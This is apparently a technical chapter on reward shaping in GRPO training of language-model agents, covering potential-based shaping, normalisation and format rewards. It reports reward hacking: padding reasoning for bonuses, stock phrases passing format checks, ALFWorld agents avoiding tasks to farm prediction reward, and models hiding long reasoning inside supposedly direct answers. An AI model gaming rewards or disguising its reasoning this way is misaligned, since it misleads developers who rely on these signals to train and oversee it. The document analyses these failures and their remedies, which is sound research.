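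In a classic example, Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes an agent that was rewarded for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but not punished for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a toy version in which four positions in a row lead to a goal worth 100, and every step has a reward of −1. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle can keep accumulating reward by moving back and forth forever. Deducting 3 for each step back fixes this, because the two steps then earn 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

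### Potential-based shaping

The repaired bicycle reward is an example of *potential-based shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that rewards of this form leave the optimal policies unchanged, and traced some well-known shaping failures to rewards without it. The developer picks a function $\Phi$, the potential, which gives every state a number. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

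$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

The proof is short. Over an episode that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent has no influence over $\Phi(s_0)$, since it doesn't choose where it starts. If $\Phi(s_N)$ is zero, every episode from a given start therefore loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did. *HarnessMDP* (2026) gives the result for whole policies, where shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the average starting potential. The ranking of policies doesn't change, so the best policy stays best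 and, as Klassen points out, nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

The condition on the final state is easy to miss. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One pays 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other pays 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the worthless ending. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops solves the problem. For a language-model agent, that includes the state in which it runs out of turns. (Without discounting, any constant shared by all endings would also work.)

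The shaping term must also use the same discount as the return, and the potential must be bounded. The potential may depend on the whole history of the episode, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes, which matters here because an agent's history includes its own reasoning. But the potential must not depend on the policy being trained.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which people sometimes overstate. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a reward term that depends on transitions must be potential-based, up to rescaling the reward, to be safe without further assumptions about the environment. Any other such term changes the best policy in some environment, but perhaps not in the developer's. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the wider set of changes that are harmless in a given task.

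### The dilemma for rewards on reasoning

A developer could try to make the reasoning bonus safe by basing it on changes in a potential $\Phi$, equal to 0.1 times the number of well-formed reasoning turns so far. Each such turn before the last still earns 0.1, but the potential has to return to zero at the end. An agent that pads for ten turns collects 0.9 over the first nine and loses 0.9 on the tenth. The bonus therefore no longer rewards padding, but it no longer encourages reasoning either.

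On Sokoban puzzles with unfamiliar symbols, the RAGEN agent that didn't reason had a success rate 7.4 percentage points higher than the one that did. If each solution earns an outcome reward of 1, the agent that didn't reason is ahead by 0.074 in average reward, and potential-based shaping preserves that gap whatever potential the developer picks. To put the reasoning agent ahead, a reward term has to favour it by more than 0.074 and so reverse their ranking. Any term that makes an agent reason where reasoning doesn't improve its results must therefore change the best policy.

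The dilemma is less severe when several policies earn the same outcome reward. Suppose an agent can solve every puzzle equally well with an accurate trace or with none. Neither outcome reward nor potential-based shaping distinguishes the two policies. A bonus of 0.01 for an accurate trace makes writing one the only optimal policy, without reducing the number of puzzles solved. The bonus changes the set of optimal policies only by removing some of them.

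Policies rarely tie exactly on outcome reward. When they nearly tie, a bonus can change which one is best, but the size of the bonus limits how much outcome reward is lost. If the bonus adds between 0 and $b$ to an episode's reward, the best policy under the combined reward can fall short of the best possible outcome reward by at most $b$, because the bonus can't make up a larger gap. With a bonus of up to 0.1 and an outcome reward of 0 or 1, that policy's success rate can be up to ten percentage points below the best achievable.

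A checker's flaws also matter most when two policies perform almost equally well. On ordinary Sokoban puzzles, the RAGEN agents did about equally well with and without reasoning, so a small bonus could easily determine whether the agent writes a trace. But the agent would receive the bonus for any trace the checker accepts, and a stock phrase in the right tags earns it as reliably as a careful analysis.

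Limited training is another complication. The theorem is about the best policy, and developers usually stop training well before the agent reaches it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what shaping does in the meantime for learners that store an estimated value for each action. Adding the shaping rewards produces the same updates as starting the learner with the potential built into its initial estimates. It works like a hint about where to begin. GRPO stores no such estimates, so the equivalence doesn't carry over directly, but a hint could still be valuable. On the eight kinds of puzzle where Yu and colleagues showed the model worked examples, useful reasoning was within its reach and outcome reward alone had not led it there. In such a case, the developer doesn't need to change the optimum, only to help the agent find it. (A bad hint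 can also slow the agent down, and the theorem offers no protection against that.)

### Why shaping cancels under GRPO

In ordinary GRPO, this shaping doesn't change the update. Yang and colleagues note that developers commonly set $\gamma$ to 1 for language models, and all the attempts in a group start from the same prompt. With a final potential of zero, shaping therefore adds the same number, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to the total reward of every attempt. If $\Phi(s_0)$ is 0.3, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 become 0.7, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3. The mean drops by 0.3 and the standard deviation doesn't change, so the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58.

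Shaping has an effect in such a set-up only if one of the conditions has failed. *PhysEDA* (2026), for example, applies shaping to chip design. The starting potential is the same for every attempt, so the baseline cancels it, but the final potential isn't zero and depends on the finished layout. The shaping term is therefore a bonus for certain layouts, which may be a good one but isn't covered by the 1999 theorem.

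True shaping helps only if the developer gives different steps of the same attempt different credit. In the earlier Sokoban attempt, the agent reasoned correctly, got beneath the box and then wandered off. If the potential is 0.5 whenever the player stands beneath the box with a clear path upwards, and 0 otherwise, getting there adds 0.5 to the reward and leaving subtracts 0.5. These cancel over the whole attempt, but with step-level credit, training can reinforce the good turn and discourage the turn that lost the position. However, a method that credits each turn only with its own change in potential ignores everything that happens later, so the theorem no longer applies, and the potential has to be a good estimate of the agent's chance of success.

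Such estimates take a lot of computation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each solution to a mathematics problem into six segments and had the model finish the solution several times from each cut. They used the share of correct endings to estimate the chance of success at that point, and credited each segment with the change in that estimate from its start to its end. With Qwen2.5-1.5B and four continuations per cut, this method beat outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates, but the continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. When both methods used the same number of tokens, outcome-only training made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead. Using one continuation per cut reduced these gaps to 6.8 points with equal tokens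 and 2.2 points with equal time.

These were single-turn problems with short solutions. Finer credit assignment could help more in long agent episodes, but each continuation would also take more compute, because the agent would have to play out the rest of the episode.

Several recent papers on language models cite the 1999 theorem, and the better ones acknowledge how little of its guarantee applies to their methods. *TACO* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, measures progress with a probe that only approximates the value of a state, and applies the result under GRPO normalisation. It calls its appeal to the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the potential only as a model of good step-level credit, because nobody knows the true chance of completing a proof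 from a given point. In web navigation, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) openly gives up the guarantee to get a signal the agent can learn from. HarnessMDP proves the theorem but sets the potential to zero in its experiments.

### When a small penalty is not small

Apart from which policy scores best, the size of the updates can also make training go wrong. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a trivial difference in reward can count as much as a real success. Worse, making an added penalty smaller may therefore not help.

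Suppose one attempt out of four breaks a formatting rule.

| Penalty | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, all attempts fail | 0, 0, 0, −0.1 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0.01, all attempts fail | 0, 0, 0, −0.01 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0.1, one attempt succeeds | 1, 0, 0, −0.1 | +1.72, −0.50, −0.50, −0.72 |
| 0.01, one attempt succeeds | 1, 0, 0, −0.01 | +1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.59 |

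When one of the four attempts succeeds, the penalty works as the developer intended. It puts the offending attempt 0.22 below the other failures, or 0.02 below if the penalty is ten times smaller. When all four attempts fail, the gap is 2.31 for either penalty. In that case, the differences in reward and the standard deviation are both proportional to the penalty, so its size cancels when one is divided by the other.

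Groups in which every attempt has the same outcome are common. An agent that solves a fifth of its puzzles will fail all four attempts in 41% of groups, and one that solves a twentieth will do so in 81%. An agent that solves 95% will succeed on all four attempts in 81% of groups. In all of these groups, the update comes entirely from the added term.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested a small added reward for prediction on agents built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents did household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld and earned 10 for success. At each step they also predicted features of the next observation, and earned or lost 0.1 times the change in their prediction score since the previous step. These changes telescope, so their total over an episode could not exceed 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. Yet at all three model sizes,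 the agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, and ended up predicting perfectly and completing no tasks. Lowering the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference.

The sum was harmless, but the training code normalised the rewards for individual steps instead. It pooled the steps of all four attempts, up to 200 in total, and divided each step's reward by the spread of that pool. In groups where every attempt failed, nearly all of that spread could come from the prediction term. When Wang removed only the division, the 4-billion-parameter agent finished at 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for an agent trained on outcomes alone. An agent with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the prediction reward added nothing useful even when it was safe. Many of these figures come from single runs, with noise of several points, but that noise is far too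 small to explain the gap between about 50% and zero.

The potential in this experiment was a score of the agent's own predictions, so it depended on the policy and the 1999 theorem did not formally apply. To separate the effect of noise from that of gaming, Wang also tried random rewards with the same variance. The success rate fell to 23.4%, but the agent didn't collapse, so amplified noise harmed training much less than an amplified reward that the agent could learn to collect.

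### Weights, caps, gates and separate normalisation

Developers have several ways to keep an added term in its place, and they behave quite differently under GRPO. Suppose that just one attempt in a group of four meets the condition for a bonus of 0.1. This is the advantage that attempt gets:

| Design | All four attempts fail | All four succeed | A different attempt succeeds, the rest fail |
|---|---|---|---|
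| Bonus added to the outcome reward | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.42 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.18 |
| Gate: bonus only for successful attempts | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Each term normalised separately, bonus weighted by 0.1 | +0.17 | +0.17 | −0.40 |

A *weight* multiplies the added term by a constant. In the first row, lowering the weight changes only the last column. Changing a weight can also have little effect when one term is much easier to earn than the other. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found this in *GDPO*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems in under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 points. The share clearly rose only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

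A *cap* limits how much the term can add to an episode's reward. It would have stopped the padding agent at the start of this section, and it guarantees, as shown above, that the best policy loses at most $b$. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly distinguishes repeated bonuses, which can favour longer episodes, from one-time bonuses, which don't accumulate but can still change which episode scores higher. However, a cap does not limit amplification. Wang's agents collapsed even though the formula for their prediction reward capped it at 0.1.

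Without division by the standard deviation, a small reward term has little influence again, which is not always what the developer wants. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, the model produced the correct format 76% of the time. With the division removed, the same change that had helped Wang's agents, the figure was 0%, probably because the format reward was now too weak beside the correctness reward.

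Liu and colleagues propose *separate normalisation* as a remedy. It computes an advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages, so the weight applies after the division and no longer cancels. It also preserves information that a plain sum loses. With two attempts and two rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO on the summed reward gives the same advantages whether the better attempt earned one reward or both. And if one reward tends to be high where the other is low, their sum hardly varies, and dividing by that small spread can turn noise into large advantages, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) applies the idea at step level. It keeps the outcome advantage for the whole attempt and adds a weighted advantage for each step, normalised over all the steps in the group.

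On the tool-calling task, separate normalisation raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76% to 81%, but the method has weaknesses. If 15 attempts out of 16 have the right format, the other gets a format advantage of −3.87 before weighting, so a rare formatting error can outweigh everything else unless the format weight is low. Liu and colleagues also rescale the combined advantages across the batch, which can bring back some amplification if almost every group has failed. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that the method still weights the rewards, and that conflicting rewards still pull the model in opposite directions. When Wang tried a version of separate normalisation on the prediction reward, the agents didn't collapse, but they did worse than agents trained on outcomes alone.

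A *gate* applies the added term only if another condition holds, usually a correct outcome. When success is rare, a gated term changes the best policy much less than an ungated one. Suppose each solved puzzle gives a reward of 1, and an agent that doesn't reason solves 9% of puzzles. With an ungated bonus of 0.1 for reasoning, that agent would average 0.09, while an agent that reasons on every attempt and solves nothing would average 0.10. With a gate, the reasoning agent has to solve at least 8.2% to score higher, because the bonus only multiplies its reward for solved puzzles by 1.1.

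Gating also improved the trade-off between length and accuracy. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with separate normalisation and from 50.2% to 53.3% with ordinary GRPO. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3% with separate normalisation and from 2.1% to 29.2% with ordinary GRPO. Only gating combined with separate normalisation improved on the untrained model in both respects. That model had scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its answers over the limit.

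A simple gate works only when outcomes are either right or wrong. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to partial credit by multiplying the outcome reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer with no outcome reward therefore can't gain by being short. In the paper's experiments, subtracting a length penalty reduced the task reward at every weight tested, while multiplying by the factor did not.

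Their comparisons also show that a gated penalty can still reduce accuracy. One existing method penalises length only in correct answers. On hard AIME problems it scored about 41%, the same as ordinary GRPO. On the easier MATH500 problems, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 76.0% with a weight of just 0.01, and to 60.5% with a weight of 0.2. Amplification would explain this pattern, since easy problems produce many groups in which every attempt succeeds, leaving the gated penalty as the only training signal. But amplification can't be the whole explanation, because the multiplying factor that Li and colleagues propose is open to the same effect and scored 88.7%.

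Another drawback of a gate on reasoning rewards is that it gives nothing to an agent that never succeeds, which is often the agent that most needs help. The Sokoban attempt that began with sound reasoning and then went off course would earn no bonus, while a lucky solution with a stock phrase in the right tags would earn the full bonus.

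## Rewards and penalties for the format of reasoning and action

The simplest reward a developer can add for reasoning depends only on its layout. Every agent already needs a format check, because a program has to find the command in the model's output before carrying it out. A format reward turns the result of that check into a number.

### How a format check works

After each turn of the Sokoban game, a parser searches the agent's output, usually with a single text pattern, for a tagged reasoning block followed by a tagged action. If the pattern matches, the game receives the moves. If it doesn't, the developer has to decide how much reward the agent loses and how the game handles the turn.

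Format checks differ in how much partial credit they give. *SATQuest* (2025), which trains models on logic problems, uses two functions adapted from the open-source project Open-R1. One gives 0.25 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once, even if the tags are in the wrong order. The other gives a reward equal to the fraction of the output taken up by a correctly ordered block, so text outside the tags lowers the reward. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to call software tools, gives 0.3 for the right tag, 0.3 if the content parses and 0.4 if it contains at least one usable call. Its parser accepts several notations, but a placeholder such as an ellipsis earns nothing. GRPO can learn only from differences in reward between attempts, so partial credit helps early in training, when a model may never get the whole format right.

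*T$^2$PO* (2026) uses two parsers to handle badly formed actions. If the strict parser fails but a relaxed one can still find the command, the training code extracts the command and flags the output as invalid. If both fail, the code stores a placeholder instead of a command. In either case, the code subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's final reward. This keeps the format penalty separate from the action's effect in the environment, so an agent that omits a tag can still learn whether its action was good.

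Agents that call tools can also game the count of valid calls. *StateForge* (2026) bases its format score on the share of calls that are valid, and gives an agent that makes no calls no credit for that share. An invalid call lowers the share and incurs a separate penalty. A well-formed call that achieves nothing still counts as valid, because the task reward accounts for that failure.

### Two reference designs

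In RAGEN, Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward for a missing reasoning or answer block. In their version of Sokoban, solving the puzzle adds 10 and each move subtracts 0.1, so a formatting error lowers the reward as much as one extra move. In Bandit, where the safe option gives 0.15, the same error removes two-thirds of that reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a bonus for following the required format. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning alone, on mathematics, coding and logic problems. It prompted the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. If both range from 0 to 1, a wrong answer in the right tags earns half the maximum. DeepSeek did not constrain the content of the reasoning because it wanted to observe how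 the reasoning developed on its own. It also avoided trained reward models on these problems because it had found that models learn to exploit them.

Other developers split the format reward into small pieces, which can add up. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), a correct answer to a school mathematics problem earns 2.0, and five layout bonuses add up to 1.7. A wrong answer with a perfect layout therefore earns 46% of the maximum. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) controls the trade-off with one number, $\lambda$. A wrong answer in the right format earns $\lambda$, and a correct answer in the wrong format earns $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, these are 0.2 and 0.8, so correctness still matters more. (Under GRPO, even a tiny format term can determine the whole update when every attempt fails, as the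 previous section explained.)

### What the check misses

A format check tests whether text is in the right place, and some checks pass even when there is no text. The pattern in *SATQuest*, for example, matches an empty reasoning block. Its second scoring function gives the full reward to an output with an empty block and a bare answer, because nothing is outside the tags.

Some developers try to prevent empty reasoning blocks by rewarding only those that contain text. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* gives a reward of 0.1 for any reasoning block that isn't empty. *TwiSTAR* (2026), a recommendation system, gives +1 for a reasoning block of at least 20 characters and −1 otherwise. "Let me think about it" has 21 characters, so it would earn the +1, and a model could meet a higher minimum by adding more padding.

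RAGEN's format penalty didn't depend on the content of the reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the reasoning shrank to a few tokens in Bandit. R1-Zero's format reward didn't depend on content either, yet the model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, while its accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The likeliest explanation is that long derivations help with competition mathematics and did little for RAGEN's small agents in simple games, so the outcome reward determined how much reasoning the models wrote in the space the format provided.

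R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. This made the traces more readable but slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the result, which is a reasonable choice if the trace is meant to be read.

### Effects on accuracy

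A format reward without an outcome reward can destroy abilities the model already had. One small open experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 school mathematics problems from a collection called GSM8K, with eight attempts at each problem and three different rewards:

| Reward | Outputs in the right format, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
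| Accuracy only | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| 70% accuracy, 30% format | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

In the format-only run, most of the fall in accuracy occurred in the first 20 steps, when accuracy dropped to 6% and correct formatting rose to 97%. An arbitrary number in the right tags earned as much as a worked solution, so the reward did nothing to preserve the model's arithmetic. Once every attempt had the right format, the advantages were zero and the reward could no longer raise or lower accuracy. The combined reward avoided this problem and reached almost the same accuracy as the accuracy-only reward. Each reward had only one run, so small differences mean little, but the format-only run's fall from 22.8% to 2.5% is too large and too steady to be noise.

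The same experiment also shows how learning the format can look like learning mathematics. In another run, the reward counted only answers inside the answer tags, and accuracy by that measure rose from 10% to 27%. But the share of outputs in the right format rose from 42% to 89%, so among correctly formatted outputs, accuracy rose only from about 24% to 30%. Most of the apparent improvement came from the model learning to use the tags. A developer can catch this by scoring the final model with a second parser that doesn't require the tags.

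Nearly everyone combines the format term with an outcome reward, but the evidence on whether the format term helps is mixed. *MEM1* (2025) trained an agent that answers questions by searching and keeps a written internal state between turns. With a format penalty, the agent learned faster but finished with an exact-match score of 0.466, compared with 0.709 for outcome reward alone. In *SSRL* (2025), which trained models to search their own knowledge in a structured way, a format reward improved results on every benchmark.

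*MEM1* imposed a severe penalty for a missing tag, deducting a full point and ending the turn, which would discourage an agent from trying anything unusual. The format term made outputs shorter in *MEM1*, and removing it made them much longer in *SSRL*. Perhaps the extra text was useful working in *MEM1* and mostly rambling in *SSRL*. If so, whether a format term helps depends on what the model would otherwise have written.

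Strict format rules can also harm training. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that adding simple format bonuses to the accuracy reward often works best for mathematics. A stricter rule allowed fewer than 70 characters after the final answer, to stop the model from continuing with gibberish. With this rule, training collapsed early and performance fell substantially.

### Paying for more than the tags

If tags alone don't produce reasoning, a developer might add reward terms for length, variety or signs of step-by-step work. Pradipta's bachelor's thesis, *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 1,000 GSM8K problems and five training runs per reward. The simplest reward gave accuracy a weight of 0.8 and format a weight of 0.2. The second added terms for length and against repetition, and the third also rewarded phrases such as "Step 1" and "First". In all three, an output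 in the wrong format received no reward.

The simplest reward reached 48.4% accuracy, compared with 22.8% for the second mixture and 29.9% for the third. Three of the five runs with the second mixture collapsed. Its length term explains much of this result. The term rises from −0.9 for a very short output to −0.1 at 500 tokens when the answer is wrong, and from 0.8 to 1.8 when it is correct. Longer outputs therefore receive more reward either way, and when all six attempts at a problem fail, the model can learn from almost nothing except length and repetition. The models wrote 412 tokens on average, compared with 287 under the simplest reward, and Pradipta describes much of the extra text as empty.

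Under the simplest reward, 64.9% of outputs contained step phrases even though these weren't rewarded, apparently because working in steps helped. Rewarding the phrases raised the share to nearly 100%, but accuracy was lower. The thesis puts accuracy among outputs with step phrases at about 50% for every reward, which is hard to reconcile with an overall accuracy of 29.9% when nearly all outputs contain them. The comparison suggests that adding reward terms for the appearance of reasoning can be worse than leaving them out, but it doesn't show whether the format term itself was useful, because all three rewards required the right format.

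Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, used penalties for two specific ways of avoiding the requested reasoning in medical exam questions. A model might state the answer inside the reasoning block without any reasoning, or write its reasoning before the block instead of in it. Their reward is

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

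$R_{\text{binary}}$ is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both are wrong. $P_{\text{structural}}$ applies when the model writes too many words before the reasoning block. For $P_{\text{answer}}$, a second model uses embeddings to measure how similar the whole reasoning block is in meaning to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it becomes the penalty. The model being trained could probably lower the similarity by surrounding the answer with medical-sounding filler.

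Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models with and without the penalties, and tested them on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks:

| Model and test | Violations, without → with penalties | Accuracy, without → with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, same kind of question | 23% → 5% | 34% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5, other health questions | 45% → 20% | 19% → 19% |
| Llama 3.2, same kind of question | 11% → 6% | 41% → 42% |
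| Llama 3.2, other health questions | 32% → 36% | 20% → 15% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen follow the format. For Llama, the benefit was small and did not carry over to unfamiliar questions. The same checks determined both the penalties and the violation rate, so the rate would fall even if the model had only learned to evade the checks. Nearly all the violations were text before the reasoning block, which fell from 13% of responses to 2%. Answers without reasoning accounted for 1% at most. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a penalty can move text into the right tags, and it offers little evidence on whether a penalty reduces skipped reasoning.

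### When the thinking moves into the answer

The opposite incentive, a reward for skipping reasoning, produces the clearest case of gaming. Long reasoning uses a lot of compute, so some developers train *hybrid reasoning models*, which decide for each question whether to think first or answer directly. A common method gives a higher reward for a correct direct answer than for a correct answer after thinking. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed how models exploit this.

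The prompt in their set-up ends with the tag that opens the thinking block. If the model's response begins by closing the block, the training code classifies it as a direct answer. But the model can close the block, reason at length in the answer section, and still receive the higher reward. In one example, a model trained with an earlier method, AutoThink, closed the block at once, reasoned through a problem about a walk to a coffee shop with the usual "Wait" and "Alternatively", closed the block a second time and gave the correct answer. On AIME problems from 2024, the supposedly direct answers from AutoThink's first training stage averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for responses that reasoned inside the thinking block.

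The rewards make this profitable. A correct answer after open thinking earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A correct direct answer earns 2 and a wrong one earns −1. Suppose the model is right with probability $q$ when it thinks. Open thinking earns $q$ on average, while the same thinking in the answer section earns

$$2q - (1-q) = 3q - 1$$

which is more than $q$ whenever $q$ is above one half. At $q = 0.8$, open thinking earns 0.8 and disguised thinking earns 1.4. Disguised thinking also beats an honest direct answer whenever thinking improves accuracy at all. The model doesn't need to plan any of this, because GRPO will favour such responses as soon as some of them turn up.

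Gan and colleagues confirmed this by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already reasoned at length, on those rewards. The share of supposedly direct answers that contained words such as "Wait" and "Double-check" was 3.9% after 100 training steps, 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500, so a short trial run would not have revealed the problem.

Earlier developers had tried two remedies for disguised thinking. Thinkless first fine-tuned its model on about two million examples, roughly 50 times as many as it used for reinforcement learning, to teach it the format of each kind of response. This nearly eliminated the problem but took a lot of computation. AdaptThink set one token limit for all direct answers, which works poorly because a complete train of thought on an easy question can be shorter than a genuine direct answer to a hard one.

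Gan and colleagues set a separate limit for each question, based on the model's own behaviour. When the model thinks openly, it then writes out a solution, which normally contains no further thinking. That solution is a good guide to how long a direct answer should be. For question $x$, let $T_x$ be the set of attempts that thought openly, and let $h(y)$ be the number of tokens that attempt $y$ wrote after closing the block. The limit is

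$$L_x = \omega\,\frac{1}{|T_x|}\sum_{y \in T_x} h(y)$$

with $\omega = 2$ to allow for normal variation. If no attempt thought openly, the limit is 1,000 tokens. The rewards then become:

| Response | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks openly | 1 | 0 |
| Direct answer within the limit | 2 | −1 |
| Direct answer over the limit | −2 | −2 |

Two problems from the paper show why the limit has to vary. On an easy fraction problem, the untrained model thought for 1,342 tokens and then wrote a 479-token solution. If that were the only open attempt, the limit would be 958 tokens, twice the solution's length. The trained model's 579-token direct answer fits within that limit, but the original thinking would not. On a hard counting problem, the untrained model's solution took 671 tokens, so the limit would be 1,342. If that limit applied to every question, a direct answer to the fraction problem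 would have just enough room to hide all the original thinking.

With the new rewards, thinking words appeared in 5.1% of direct answers after 500 steps, compared with 94.2% before. This is better evidence than the violation rates in the medical study because the reward was based on length and the test on thinking words, although a model could still think briefly without using any of those words. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.0% to 41.0%, while average response length fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.2 points, and its responses also became half as long. On graduate-level science questions, which were not in the training, the small model lost one point and again used about half as many tokens.

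Most of that saving came from shorter open thinking rather than from skipping it. On the 2024 AIME problems, the trained model answered directly only 1.7% of the time, yet its average response length halved. Training cut responses off at about 16,000 tokens, which may have discouraged long thinking regardless of the limit on direct answers. The new rewards did stop the model from disguising its thinking, but they probably explain only part of the saving.

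Removing the bonus for direct answers wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examined training on Qwen3-8B in which the reward depended only on correctness. GRPO still assigned higher advantages to responses that resembled thinking, and a single update moved the model towards its thinking mode. When thinking helps, outcome reward encourages it, even outside the tags meant for it. A developer who measures reasoning only inside the tags could therefore record a decline when the reasoning has only moved outside them.

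### Getting the format without a reward

Format rewards can be gamed and don't ensure useful reasoning, so developers may want to consider whether they need them. There are four main alternatives, which can be combined.

*Supervised warm-up* teaches the format by example before reinforcement learning starts. After warm-up, the video model in *Video-ToC* (2026) used the correct format in every test response, whether or not later training included a format reward. Accuracy on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.3 points with and without the reward, so the developers left it out. Warm-up takes little effort for simple tags. The main objection is that examples also teach a style of reasoning. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero because it suspected that human patterns would limit what the model explored, though it later used thousands of examples to make R1's traces readable.

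A penalty for invalid actions can still help after warm-up. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) trained an agent with a budget of six actions per task. Giving action tokens four times the normal weight during warm-up cut invalid actions from 4.1% to 1.7% and raised the agent's score from 0.464 to 0.510. Removing the penalty of 0.15 for invalid actions during reinforcement learning lowered the score from 0.510 to 0.467 and raised the share of attempts that used up the whole budget from 13% to 21%. Invalid actions waste the limited budget, so penalising them is more closely connected to the task than penalising missing reasoning tags.

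*Constrained decoding* blocks any token that would break the format during generation, so every output parses from the first training step and there is no format reward to exploit. But it only enforces syntax, so the model can still leave the reasoning block empty unless the rules forbid it, and can fill it with irrelevant text even then. Blocking tokens can also force the model to write text it would otherwise rarely produce. The training code has to apply the same blocking when it computes the probability ratio $\rho$ for the update, or it will compare probabilities from two different distributions.

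*Rejecting malformed output* can enforce a format without a separate reward. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains a model that reasons in rounds and adds a summary of each round to the next prompt. If the parser can't find the summary, the process stops and the attempt earns little or nothing. The paper argues that a separate format reward would be largely redundant and might encourage superficial template matching. Rejection works here because the next round needs the summary. Sokoban needs only the moves, so an output with no reasoning wouldn't naturally be rejected.

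Rejecting invalid calls can also make a capable agent look incompetent. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) gave models altered versions of familiar tool interfaces, and compared rejecting invalid calls with executing the original calls they corresponded to. When the alteration merged all the tools, executing the original calls raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 69 percentage points, because the model often chose the right action but used its old name. In training, rejection would have penalised those good decisions along with the bad syntax. On another altered interface, however, Qwen2.5-14B did 13 points better when the program rejected invalid calls and let it try again, perhaps because it could then choose a different action.

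The last option is to *drop the term* once compliance is high. By then the bonus cancels out of the advantages in most groups, and its only remaining effect is to penalize occasional errors, sometimes far too heavily. Dropping it is safe if the task reward still depends on the format, as it does when the scorer reads only the answer tags. If the scorer accepts an answer anywhere in the output, compliance can decay, as in the accuracy-only run above, where it fell from 39% to 6%. A developer can guard against this by continuing to measure compliance and restoring the term if compliance drops.

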